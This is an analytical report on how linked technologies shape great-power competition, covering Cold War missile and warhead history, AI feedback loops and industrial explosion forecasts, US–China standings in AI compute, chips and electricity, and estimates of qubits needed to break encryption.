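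Ding's explanation is machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. American gunmakers had developed tools that made interchangeable parts. The toolmakers then sold similar machines to makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. A toolmaker that solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution to the next, so unrelated industries improved together. Ding reports that by 1907 American manufacturers used more than twice as much machinery per worker as British or German ones. The United States also trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, although Germany was ahead in advanced research.

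Electricity followed the same pattern, but too late to explain America's rise before 1914. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors drove only about 5% of the machinery in American factories in 1900. Factory owners had begun to rebuild their plants around the new motors by the time the share passed half, around 1920, nearly forty years after Edison's station opened.

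Ding's other main test is Japan. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would overtake the United States through its strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japan took the lead in memory chips, but American firms in many industries adopted computers more widely, and American universities trained more people to program them. By Maddison's estimates, Japanese output per person reached about 81% of the American level in 1990, then fell to 73% by 2000.

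### Objections to Ding

The United States in 1900 had a huge domestic market, plentiful land and minerals, and expensive labour. Each of these gave manufacturers a reason to buy machines, and each could have made the country rich in other ways too. The wide spread of machine tools and America's fast growth may each have contributed to the other. Similarly, Japan's share and property prices collapsed after 1989, and its banks spent the next decade dealing with bad loans. This would have held back growth however many computers Japanese companies bought.

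The two theories are also hard to distinguish. Electricity counts as both a leading sector and a general-purpose technology. In the 1990s the United States led in using computers, but also in microprocessors and software, which were among the newest industries of the time. A supporter of the leading-sector view could argue that Japan had led in chips that mattered less.

Output per person is only one kind of power. In 1913, Germany's chemical industry opened its first full-scale plant for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air. When the British navy cut off imports of Chilean nitrate a year later, this process supplied raw material for explosives, which allowed Germany to go on fighting. American textile firms, meanwhile, ran short of German dyes. Spreading a technology at home is a safer strategy when nobody can cut off the supply.

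In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding said that the book is about how technology, if it was the driving force, made Britain the most productive economy, and isn't meant to explain everything about Britain's rise. On this narrower reading, the evidence from 1870 to 1914 counts strongly against the view that leading in the newest industry is enough, but it is weaker evidence that wide adoption was the main cause of America's success.

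### How a lighter bomb brought the missile forward

In January 1951 the US Air Force hired the aircraft company Convair to study a missile that could carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles. Half the warheads had to land within 1,500 feet of the target (Neufeld 1990, the Air Force's official history). Convair's design, called Atlas, was 160 feet tall, according to Warren Museum's *Atlas (SM-65)*. Air Force staff doubted that it would work, and many senior officers were pilots who preferred bombers. In 1953 they agreed on a slow programme to produce an operational missile by 1965, according to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile Historic Resource Study*.

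The weight of the warhead mattered so much because of the rocket equation:

*v* = *u* · ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁)

Here *v* is the speed the rocket gains, *u* is the speed of its exhaust, *m*₀ is its mass at launch and *m*₁ is its mass when the fuel has run out. An intercontinental missile needs to reach about 7 kilometres a second. If the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres a second, *m*₀ must be about ten times *m*₁, and gravity and air resistance raise that ratio further. So each extra pound of warhead adds at least ten pounds at launch, and the extra tanks and engines needed to lift it add more.

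A missile with a more powerful warhead can also be less accurate, because the radius of destruction grows with the cube root of the yield. In 1953 the plans still assumed that Atlas would carry a bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki, with a yield of about 20 kilotons. A one-megaton bomb is 50 times as powerful, and the cube root of 50 is about 3.7. With the larger bomb, a missile that had to land within 1,500 feet could miss by about 5,500 feet and do the same damage.

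The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952 that yielded more than 10 megatons. It weighed some 80 tons, so no missile could have carried it. The following year Trevor Gardner, an Air Force official who wanted faster progress on missiles, set up a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann. Gardner asked the members to predict how much a nuclear weapon of a given yield would weigh in six or seven years. They expected a one-megaton warhead to weigh around 1,500 pounds. They also recommended relaxing the accuracy requirement to two or three nautical miles, a much larger change than the cube-root rule alone would justify.

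In February 1954 the committee and the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, separately concluded that an intercontinental missile could be ready within six years. Neufeld reports that the Air Force gave Atlas its highest development priority on 14 May. President Eisenhower later made it a national priority. The design shrank from seven engines to five and then three. Atlas became operational in 1959, about six years before the date in the 1953 plan and slightly ahead of the committee's forecast.

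Von Neumann's committee made an unusually good forecast of a coupled technology. It estimated how good the fastest-improving part would be by the time the missile was ready, and redesigned the missile around that estimate. The bottleneck in 1951 had been the combination of a heavy bomb and an impossible accuracy requirement. The bomb then became lighter and the requirement looser at the same time.

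But the forecast was also a plan that the government then funded. According to the U.S. Department of State's declassified *Memorandum of Discussion at the 443d NSC Meeting* (1960), Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, told the National Security Council in May 1960 that the United States had spent $9–10 billion on long-range missiles, nearly all of it since 1953. Engines had also become more powerful, and in 1952 engineers had found a nose cone that could survive the heat of re-entry. Intelligence reports of Soviet progress made funding easier to get. The lighter warhead was probably what persuaded the sceptics, but nobody can say how many of the six years it saved by itself.

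York also explained why the United States had given missiles so little attention before 1953. It already had bombers, and bases close enough to the Soviet Union for them to reach their targets, while the Soviet Union had no such bases near America. This lead in the older technology gave the United States less reason to hurry with missiles.

Time's *Missiles Away* reported that lighter hydrogen warheads would also make 1,500-mile missiles enormously valuable. By the summer of 1956, according to York, designers could see that a missile four-tenths the size of the Army's Jupiter would be big enough for its warhead. Solid fuel was improving at the same time, and liquid-fuelled rockets were unsuitable for submarines. Lighter warheads and better solid fuel together led to Polaris, a missile small and safe enough to launch from under the sea. Solid fuel then led to Minuteman, whose second version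 created much of the early market for integrated circuits.

### How a heavier bomb helped to launch Sputnik

Soviet engineers also found that whether a missile was worth building depended on the bomb it carried. In November 1953, Malyshev and three other officials told the Soviet leaders that the new R-5 missiles worked well but would cost about a million roubles each (*Memorandum by V. A. Malyshev, et. al., to the Presidium*, 1953). Using one to deliver a ton of ordinary explosive would be a waste. An atomic warhead would make the missile worth the money, so they proposed to build one.

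Intercontinental missiles were meant to carry hydrogen bombs, and the Soviet Union was behind in developing them. The bomb it tested in August 1953 released about a tenth as much energy per kilogram as the first hydrogen bombs that American aircraft could carry, according to *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017). In October Malyshev asked the rocket designer Sergei Korolev to allow for a three-ton hydrogen charge, which brought the whole warhead to 5.5 tons. Korolev's planned rocket could have carried that only 5,500 kilometres, not far enough to reach the United States. The history site RussianSpaceWeb suggests that Korolev was probably pleased, because the new demand gave him an excuse to build a rocket powerful enough for space.

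The resulting rocket, the R-7, had not yet flown when Soviet designers produced a lighter and more powerful bomb. In April 1956, Khrunichev, Zhukov and colleagues reported in *Note by the CC CPSU Regarding the Arming of R-7 Rockets* that the planned charge weighed 3,400 kilograms and would yield 1.5 megatons, while a new design tested the previous November would weigh 2,900 kilograms and yield 2 megatons. They proposed putting the new charge on the existing rocket, which would add 200 to 300 kilometres to its range. By then it was too late to start again with a smaller rocket.

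The R-7 missile was not ready for use as a weapon in 1957. A test flight on 7 September went normally until the warhead section hit the rest of the rocket as it separated, then broke up on re-entry, as earlier ones had. A satellite doesn't have to survive re-entry, and on 4 October an R-7 put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit, according to RussianSpaceWeb.

At the May 1960 meeting, Eisenhower said the discussion explained why the Soviets had such large missiles. York agreed that the Soviets had settled on their design when everyone thought a big explosion required a very heavy warhead. Atlas was only about half as big as the Soviet rocket and became available for space work two years later. American satellites had instead gone up on smaller missiles, with about a tenth of the thrust. Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, said that making Atlas smaller had been the right military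 decision but had left the country without large rockets for space.

Gates and York were defending their own department, and it suited them to believe that the United States was behind in space because its bombs were better. But the Soviet documents support their main point, because they show that the heavy warhead came first and the large rocket followed.

The warhead doesn't explain very well why the Soviet Union reached orbit first. Sputnik weighed only 84 kilograms. In September 1956, more than a year before Sputnik's launch, the US Army launched a rocket that could probably have put a small satellite into orbit if its last stage had carried fuel. The US government had given the job of launching a satellite to a different programme, which was late. The R-7's size mattered more afterwards. In November 1957 it launched a satellite of about 500 kilograms with a dog on board, while the first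 American satellite, launched in January 1958, weighed 14 kilograms.

The R-7's size was a handicap in the missile race. The rocket took hours to prepare and needed enormous launch sites, and the Soviet Union deployed only a handful. Backward bomb design, which had made such a large rocket necessary, therefore hurt the Soviet Union in missiles even though it helped in space.

### What a few chosen cases can prove

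A lead in one technology does not always carry over to the technologies linked to it, since the country with the lighter bombs did not have the heavier satellites. Documents can also show that a link was real, when the people involved wrote down their reasons at the time. The Soviet notes of 1953 and 1956 are stronger evidence of a link than a later explanation would be.

Historical cases can't show how often links between technologies matter, because historians choose the ones in which a link produced something. Few accounts of linked technologies mention the nuclear-powered aircraft. Reactors and jet engines were both improving quickly after the war, and the United States spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 on combining them, but no aircraft flew on nuclear power. A fair estimate of how often links matter would have to count failures like this, and nobody knows how many there were.

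Another difficulty is that Ding's book has only three main cases, from Britain's industrial revolution to the contest with Japan. A theory no better than a coin toss would fit all three one time in eight. That chance rises if a scholar can decide afterwards which technology was important in each period, whether iron machinery, machine tools, electricity or computers.

A stricter test would fix the list of linked technologies before looking at the results, as Acemoglu and colleagues did with patents. They had hundreds of fields to compare, but there have been only a few contests between great powers since Newcomen's first engine.

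## Which links decide who leads in AI, and where do the United States and China stand?

In the 1950s the United States had lighter bombs than the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union had heavier satellites. The lead in AI is also split. The United States has the best models and far more computing power than China, while China builds power stations and factories much faster. Which of these advantages matters more depends largely on which feedback loop contributes most to AI progress.

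### Three loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own progress. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a period in which AI systems design better AI systems and progress becomes very fast.

- **Software.** AI takes over the work of researchers at AI companies. Better training methods give better models, which then find better training methods.
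- **Chip technology.** AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The same factories then make better chips, which run better AI.
- **Chip production.** AI and robots mine the materials, build the chip factories and run them, so the number of chips grows.

The table gives their estimates for each loop. The last column uses effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better software. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

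| Loop | Main time lag | Chance that it accelerates alone | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months, to train a new model | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months, to bring new technology into factories and make enough new chips | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude |

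Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough. For software, they get 12 orders of magnitude by assuming that the first AI to match top human experts will need 10^29 calculations to train. A human brain learns with about 10^24, so software could improve by five orders of magnitude before it is as efficient as the brain, and they guess that a further seven are possible. Chips could improve by about two orders of magnitude with the current type of technology, and by six if engineers approached the minimum energy that physics allows for ordinary computing. They base the five orders of magnitude for chip production on the energy that people could capture on Earth.

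A loop accelerates if doubling the effort put into it more than doubles the result. This is the single-loop version of the threshold for two coupled technologies. For software, the best estimate is that doubling research effort produces 1.2 doublings of progress, but the range is 0.4 to 3.6, so the loop could easily slow down instead. For chips, each past doubling of research inputs produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Those inputs include equipment as well as people's thinking, so the return to thinking alone is lower.

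The case for acceleration in chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so even a small improvement in robot design is enough for acceleration, unless raw materials become too hard to extract. Chip production is therefore the loop most likely to accelerate, even though it is the slowest.

Davidson and colleagues think that software and chip technology together have a 75% chance of accelerating, and all three loops together 90%. These estimates apply only once AI does all of the work, and they leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. Cunningham and colleagues found that the software loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but this doesn't conflict with the estimates because they studied AI that still shares the work with people.

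The loops will probably start in the order shown in the table. AI companies can record their own programmers at work and test software in seconds. Chip researchers pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship and need physical experiments. Building a chip factory involves an even wider range of tasks, and automating many of them would require robots, which have improved more slowly than other kinds of AI.

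### Who gains from each loop

The software loop needs only good algorithms and chips that already exist. Most of the world's AI computing power and most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, so Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to happen there first. If it went far enough, one country or even one company could end up with most of the power.

The chip technology loop would also need the firms that supply chipmakers. Many are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments would gain some influence over the pace. The chip production loop would also need mines, construction firms and power stations. This loop would spread power most widely, and it would favour countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia. Authoritarian governments might have a further advantage because they can hold down consumption and invest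 more.

Much therefore depends on how far software can improve before it needs more chips. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, a software explosion slows after three orders of magnitude of improvement, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The leader would then have to wait for better chips and new factories, and rivals would have time to catch up. In another scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months. AI would then be good enough to shorten the delays in chip-making, and an early lead in software could become a lead in industry too. A third possibility is that nothing accelerates until robots are building chip factories, in which case today's lead in models might matter little.

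### Robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) extends the chip production loop to industry as a whole. Once robots can do every job in a factory, including making robots, output can grow without more workers. Davidson and Hadshar expect this growth to start later and go more slowly than the intelligence explosion. A company that has trained a powerful model can run millions of copies at once, but making millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design.

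Until robots are good enough, AI could direct human workers, watching through phone cameras and advising each person. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold. They estimate a factor of two from bringing ordinary workers closer to the level of the best, three from running firms better, and two from office workers moving to manual jobs. Multiplying these figures assumes the gains don't overlap, but they probably do, since running a firm better partly means getting more output from its workers.

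Fully automatic factories would come next. With today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run them, the number of robots might double in about a year. The last doubling took six years. Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. In the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings of production. If robots followed the same pattern, the first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, and the next three three months each. A thousandfold increase would take less than five and a half years, compared with ten if every doubling took a year.

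In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) gets a similar starting speed by a different method. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder starts with US government tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others and which machines and buildings it owns. After replacing the workers with robots and computer chips, Binder uses a method from John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. In this calculation, output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included.

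That is a maximum, reached only if almost all output goes back into building more industry. If people consumed half of the output, the doubling time would be 20 months. Growth would also start slowly, because there would be few robots at first. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles about four years after AGI arrives and doubles again two years later.

Binder answers the objection that some jobs will be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that most people can learn the remaining task. If it required years of training, labour would run short much sooner.

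### Losing in AI and winning in industry

The industrial explosion would start later and depend on different strengths, so the winner in AI might not win in industry. In Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI but still win the race to industrial dominance.

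They also discuss why having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance, since economies have recently taken roughly 30 years to double. This holds only if the extra output comes from better technology and not simply from using the same technology on a larger scale. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, or three doublings, but American technology is clearly not 90 years ahead.

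A simple calculation shows when a late starter could win. Suppose both countries' automated industries double at the same rate, but the late starter has *s* times as much industry to begin with. To stay in front, the early starter needs a head start of at least

doubling time × log₂(*s*)

If output doubles every year, a one-year head start lets the early starter match a rival that begins with twice as much industry. A head start of six to nine months would only be enough to match a rival that begins with 1.4 to 1.7 times as much. Binder points out that a two-year head start would mean four times the production. If industry took 20 months to double, two years would mean only 2.3 times the production. So the faster industry grows, the more an early lead in AI matters relative to a large industrial base.

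In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that with unlimited money and demand, a new robot factory would take 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. If robot production doubled every year, that difference of at least 15 months would mean at least 2.4 times as much output. However, American firms could convert existing car plants in 6 to 10 months, as Ford did when it switched a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles. China's advantage would therefore be largest once other countries had run out of old factories to convert.

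The idea that robots will soon multiply quickly has weaker support. Denain and Rivière give these figures for world production in 2025.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

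Robotic arms do most of the factory work in this list, and their production is growing slowly. Humanoid production is growing fast from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. It is also limited by the supply of reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. At today's reducer output, manufacturers could build about 500,000 humanoids a year if every suitable reducer went into them.

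Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become extremely useful at the end of 2027. They consider worldwide production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Even 10 million would be few compared with the billions of people who do physical work. These forecasts leave out robots that build other robots and assume that ordinary human managers run the factories, so they cover only the period before an industrial explosion. The estimates suggest that this period would last several years, long enough for a country behind in AI to catch up.

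A country that won on Earth might also hit limits that its rival could escape by expanding into space. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that collecting all the sun's energy from space would let chip production grow by another nine orders of magnitude. In a November 2026 podcast, Forethought discussed whether an American lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead in industry, since SpaceX could have about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service.

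### Where the two countries stood in late 2026

Each country leads in some parts of the chain from electricity to AI models. These are the most recent figures for each part.

| Part of the chain | Date of figure | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | November 2026 | The US leads by 6 to 9 months |
| Total AI computing power | October–November 2026 | The US has 7 to 9 times as much |
| Large data centres | November 2026 | Huawei's Horinger site has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee |
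| AI chips | September 2026 | Nvidia is ahead of Huawei by about 25 times in total computing power produced |
| New electricity capacity since 2020 | November 2026 | China has added about 10 times as much |
| Time to build a robot factory | April 2026 | 6 to 9 months in China, 2 years or more in most Western countries |

The estimate for models comes from Dan Wang's Hoover Institution essay *America and China*, in Freedom Frequency. Wang thinks the United States has about seven times China's computing power. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine times.

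Such a ratio can be converted into time. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. If China's capacity grew at that pace, it would increase sevenfold in 20 months (2.8 doublings) and ninefold in 22 months (3.2 doublings), reaching the present American level in a little under two years. The United States would have added capacity by then, and a shortage of chips could make China's growth slower than the world's.

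The Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to identify its cooling units. They calculated how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. They then used records of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably there. They estimated that the data centre had as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, had about 14 times as much.

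That gap is probably wider now. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page listed 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would put Horinger at about 5.5% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page projects that the Chinese site will grow by about 74% by early 2028, while world capacity would roughly quadruple by then at its recent growth rate. Comparing single sites can exaggerate a national gap, though, because two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger and several companies share Colossus 2.

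China is short of advanced chips. The United States and its allies restrict sales to China of these chips and the machines that make them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, find that Huawei makes fewer and less powerful chips than Nvidia, and they think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that it might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. Cottier and Bye's figures for the two chips give almost the same ratio.

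When one shortage is solved, another may limit production. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory makers expand. Over the same two years, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei hopes to improve its processors by stacking circuits vertically, but the first AI chip made this way isn't due until 2030.

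Electricity, by contrast, is plentiful in China. The country has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against about 200 in the United States, and has 39 nuclear plants under construction, against none in the United States, according to Freedom Frequency. The computers at Horinger use 170 megawatts, less than a ten-thousandth of the capacity China has added. Cheap power partly makes up for inefficient chips, because Huawei can link more of them together. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes clusters of 15,488 chips. But cheap power doesn't fix a shortage of chips, and as Shilov's title indicates, Huawei can't yet meet demand in China.

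Chinese AI companies are nevertheless moving to domestic chips. DeepSeek, for example, uses Huawei's chips for inference (answering users' requests), which is easier than training to spread over many weaker chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a Chinese cluster of 50,000 chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible and how close China is to training frontier models entirely on its own hardware.

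Chinese firms lead in at least one type of robot, the four-legged kind. Unitree has about 40% of the world market for these, Denain and Rivière report, and Chinese makers have undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics by more than 90%. Their suppliers, factories and customers are often in the same cities, so they can improve a design quickly. China also seems well placed to clear the bottleneck in reducers, where its manufacturers are investing heavily and taking business from Japanese ones.

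### Different races

These standings may mislead if the two countries want different things. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says Chinese AI companies focus more on making models efficient, getting people to use them, and building AI into physical products. China is also trying to build almost every part of the chip supply chain at home. In this view, a six-month gap in the best models matters less to China than to an American company. Ding's theory that leadership goes to the country that spreads a technology most widely would support the Chinese approach.

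However, China's priorities are partly a response to scarcity. Brookings lists limited access to computing power and capital among their causes, alongside government policy. A company that can't get enough chips has to make its models efficient. Chinese companies might put more effort into frontier models if they had the chips, so their present focus may not last.

Wang used to think that China was better placed in the long run if it could make or buy enough advanced chips, because it had almost every other advantage, including electricity, researchers and a government that pushes AI into manufacturing. A Stanford survey found that 84% of people in China were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. Wang has since grown more doubtful. The gap in computing power is still widening, and Wang expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to approach the best American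 ones. China's economy is also weak, and its AI companies have to fear their own government.

### How long an AI lead lasts

A lead of six to nine months is long for some loops and short for others. In that time, an AI company can train two or three generations of models if each takes three months. It could not replace its stock of chips, because Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think that doing so takes about a year, and it could complete only part of a new chip factory. So the present American lead could decide a race driven by software alone, but it is short compared with the delays in chip production.

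The American lead in AI is only six to nine months, smaller than the US advantage in computing power would suggest. According to Parrack, a leading American AI company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because not all experiments can run at once. Even so, the American company should gain nearly six months on its rival every year, so something must be limiting the lead.

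Copying is the most likely explanation. Wang notes that Chinese engineers have kept up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. *Agreements Have a Clock* models copying as a pursuer closing a fixed share of the gap each year. On that model, if American research is 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research and the lead stays at six to nine months, Chinese companies must be closing between about 60% and 95% of the gap each year. If American companies cut that rate in half, the lead would eventually settle at 12 to 18 months. These figures are only illustrative, because the 1.9 is a rough estimate and the lead may not be steady.

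Theft of AI models could erase the lead at once, and Parrack warns that AI companies are not on track to protect their models from a determined foreign government. In the same model of copying, a country that lost its whole lead to theft would regain only about four months of it in the first year. However, the country that stole the models would still have fewer chips to run them on. With nine times as much computing power, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers of the same quality. Parrack therefore argues that the United States could slow frontier research for the sake of safety, as long as it kept its advantage in chips and improved its security.

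That advantage would be smaller if China pooled its computers and the United States did not. The nine-to-one ratio compares whole countries, but American capacity belongs to competing companies. A single American company has only 3.5 times as much computing capacity as a Chinese one, and it might have less than a Chinese national project.

A lead of a few months also matters more when progress is faster. If research ran ten times as fast as today, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at the present rate. Competitors would have to copy faster too, which they might manage if they had good AI of their own. If people did the copying at human speed, a product that took them six months to reverse-engineer would be badly out of date by the time they finished.

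### Can one country pull away from the rest?

If growth accelerates, even a moderate lead might become overwhelming. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) illustrates this with an equation in which a country's growth rate rises with its output:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* · *Y*₀ · *t*)

Here *Y*₀ is the country's output at the start, *t* is time in years and *k* sets the pace of growth. Suppose two countries have outputs of 2 and 1, and *k* is 0.05. At first the larger grows at 10% a year and the smaller at 5%. After eight years the larger has an output of 10 and the smaller about 1.7, so the larger country's output has gone from twice the smaller's to six times.

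The equation treats each country in isolation, but countries that trade grow partly as a group. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if every country had the same technology, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. To pull away, a country or group of allies would need more than half of world output. The essay argues that this is possible, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar shift in the balance between the United States and the rest of the world would raise the US share to about 70%.

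Supply chains are a harder problem. No country can make advanced chips alone, and the United States would have to recreate ASML's expertise before it could replace ASML's machines. Many of the factories and workers that American AI would need are also abroad. For example, an American company might earn the most by selling AI to German manufacturers, who would then build their new robots in Germany, where the government could tax them and engineers could study them. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales by American companies.

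Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. Export controls on chips, a limited version of such an effort, seem to have slowed China's growth in computing power much more than its progress in AI models, probably because it is harder to stop ideas from spreading than to block shipments of chips.

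The two countries depend on each other. If Chinese firms come to dominate reducers and other robot parts, China could restrict exports to American robot makers, much as the United States now restricts chip exports. Each side would then have something to bargain with, as in Choi and Gerlach's model.

### If the loops are weak

Much of the case for a decisive winner rests on acceleration that nobody has seen. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give the software loop only an even chance of accelerating on its own. The 80% estimate for chip production depends on robots that can do every job in a chip factory, and no such robots exist. Davidson and Hadshar describe their work on the industrial explosion as a rough research note. Real production may also hit a series of smaller bottlenecks like the one in reducers, each taking a year or two to clear.

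The contest would still matter if the loops were weak. RAND argued in 2025 that Chinese models might match American ones while the United States kept a large advantage in total computing power, and so in the number of AI systems it could put to work. Having the best model would then matter less than how many copies a country could run and how well its firms used them. That would give the United States an advantage for as long as chips are scarce. If China overcame its chip shortage, its electricity and factories would matter much more.

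## Is AI already bringing other technologies forward?

The case for the chip loop depends on AI speeding up work outside its own software. To show that AI has brought a technology forward, researchers would have to estimate when it would have arrived without AI, and they rarely try. They usually report that one step got faster or that a design got better. The finished technology may still arrive no sooner if another step is the bottleneck. The best evidence so far comes from chips, quantum computing and surveys of scientists.

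### Chips

AI has already designed parts of finished chips. Google's TPUs contain AlphaChip's layouts and one of AlphaEvolve's circuits, which shows that the designs work but not that the TPUs arrived earlier. OpenAI's work on AMD's graphics processor comes closer to measuring the time saved. If the best parts made a year of ordinary progress in under five months, AI brought those parts forward by at least seven months. The processor as a whole gained less time if its other parts improved less.

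The boldest figures are for chip architecture, the early stage when engineers decide which units a chip will have and how data will move between them. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, reports early results suggesting that AI can cut this stage from ten months or more to under ten weeks. The proposed system would generate and test thousands of structurally different designs a week, while human teams seriously consider perhaps 50 to 100 for each generation of chips.

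Sankaralingam tested the part that generates ideas by giving it problems from published papers with the solutions removed. It produced a workable mechanism in 95% of 165 runs. About a third of its answers matched the published solution, and most of the others were valid alternatives. The language models may have seen some of these papers in training. Someone had also already identified each problem, and Sankaralingam considers identifying problems the scarce part of the work.

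How much sooner a chip would arrive depends on how much of the project is spent on architecture. The hypothetical chip described earlier needed 24 months of design and 12 months of manufacturing and testing. If architecture takes 12 of the design months and AI cuts it to two, the project takes 26 months instead of 36. Making architecture six times faster therefore makes the whole project only about 1.4 times faster.

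The factories are a separate constraint. According to Sankaralingam, a new generation of manufacturing process used to take 18 to 24 months and now takes three to four years. Each generation also brings a smaller gain in how many transistors fit on a chip. Better architecture can make up for some of this by making better use of the same transistors. For example, a language model first processes a request, which takes a lot of calculation, and then generates its answer, which mostly depends on fast memory. Using different hardware for the two steps can raise output 1.8 to 2.5 times, yet the industry went on selling uniform chips for years. Sankaralingam thinks an automated search would have found this opportunity sooner, though that is easier to say in hindsight.

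### How large a machine would break encryption?

A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. None exists yet, so researchers estimate how large one would have to be. The basic unit of a quantum computer is the physical qubit, often a single atom or a small superconducting circuit. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so engineers plan to combine many of them into each reliable "logical" qubit.

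The usual benchmark is RSA-2048, a cipher that an attacker can break by splitting a 617-digit number into its two prime factors. Gidney and Ekerå estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (May 2019) that this would take 20 million physical qubits. A 2025 follow-up by Gidney alone, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, cut the estimate about twentyfold under the same hardware assumptions.

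Two much lower estimates followed in early 2026. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the Australian company Iceberg Quantum, puts the number of qubits needed below 100,000. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the start-up Oratomic and Caltech, covers machines made of atoms that lasers can move around. Its figure of 10,000 is for elliptic-curve encryption with 256-bit keys (ECC-256), which a quantum computer could break more easily than RSA-2048. Bitcoin's digital signatures rely on this kind of encryption.

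All the estimates in the table assume about one error in every 1,000 operations. A cycle is one round of checking for errors.

| Date of estimate | Cipher | Physical qubits | Running time | Cycle time | Connections between qubits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 1 microsecond | Nearest neighbours |
| May 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | 1 microsecond | Nearest neighbours |
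| February 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | About a month | 1 microsecond | Some longer-range |
| March 2026 | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | 1 millisecond | Movable atoms |
| March 2026 | ECC-256 | 26,000 | 10 days | 1 millisecond | Movable atoms |

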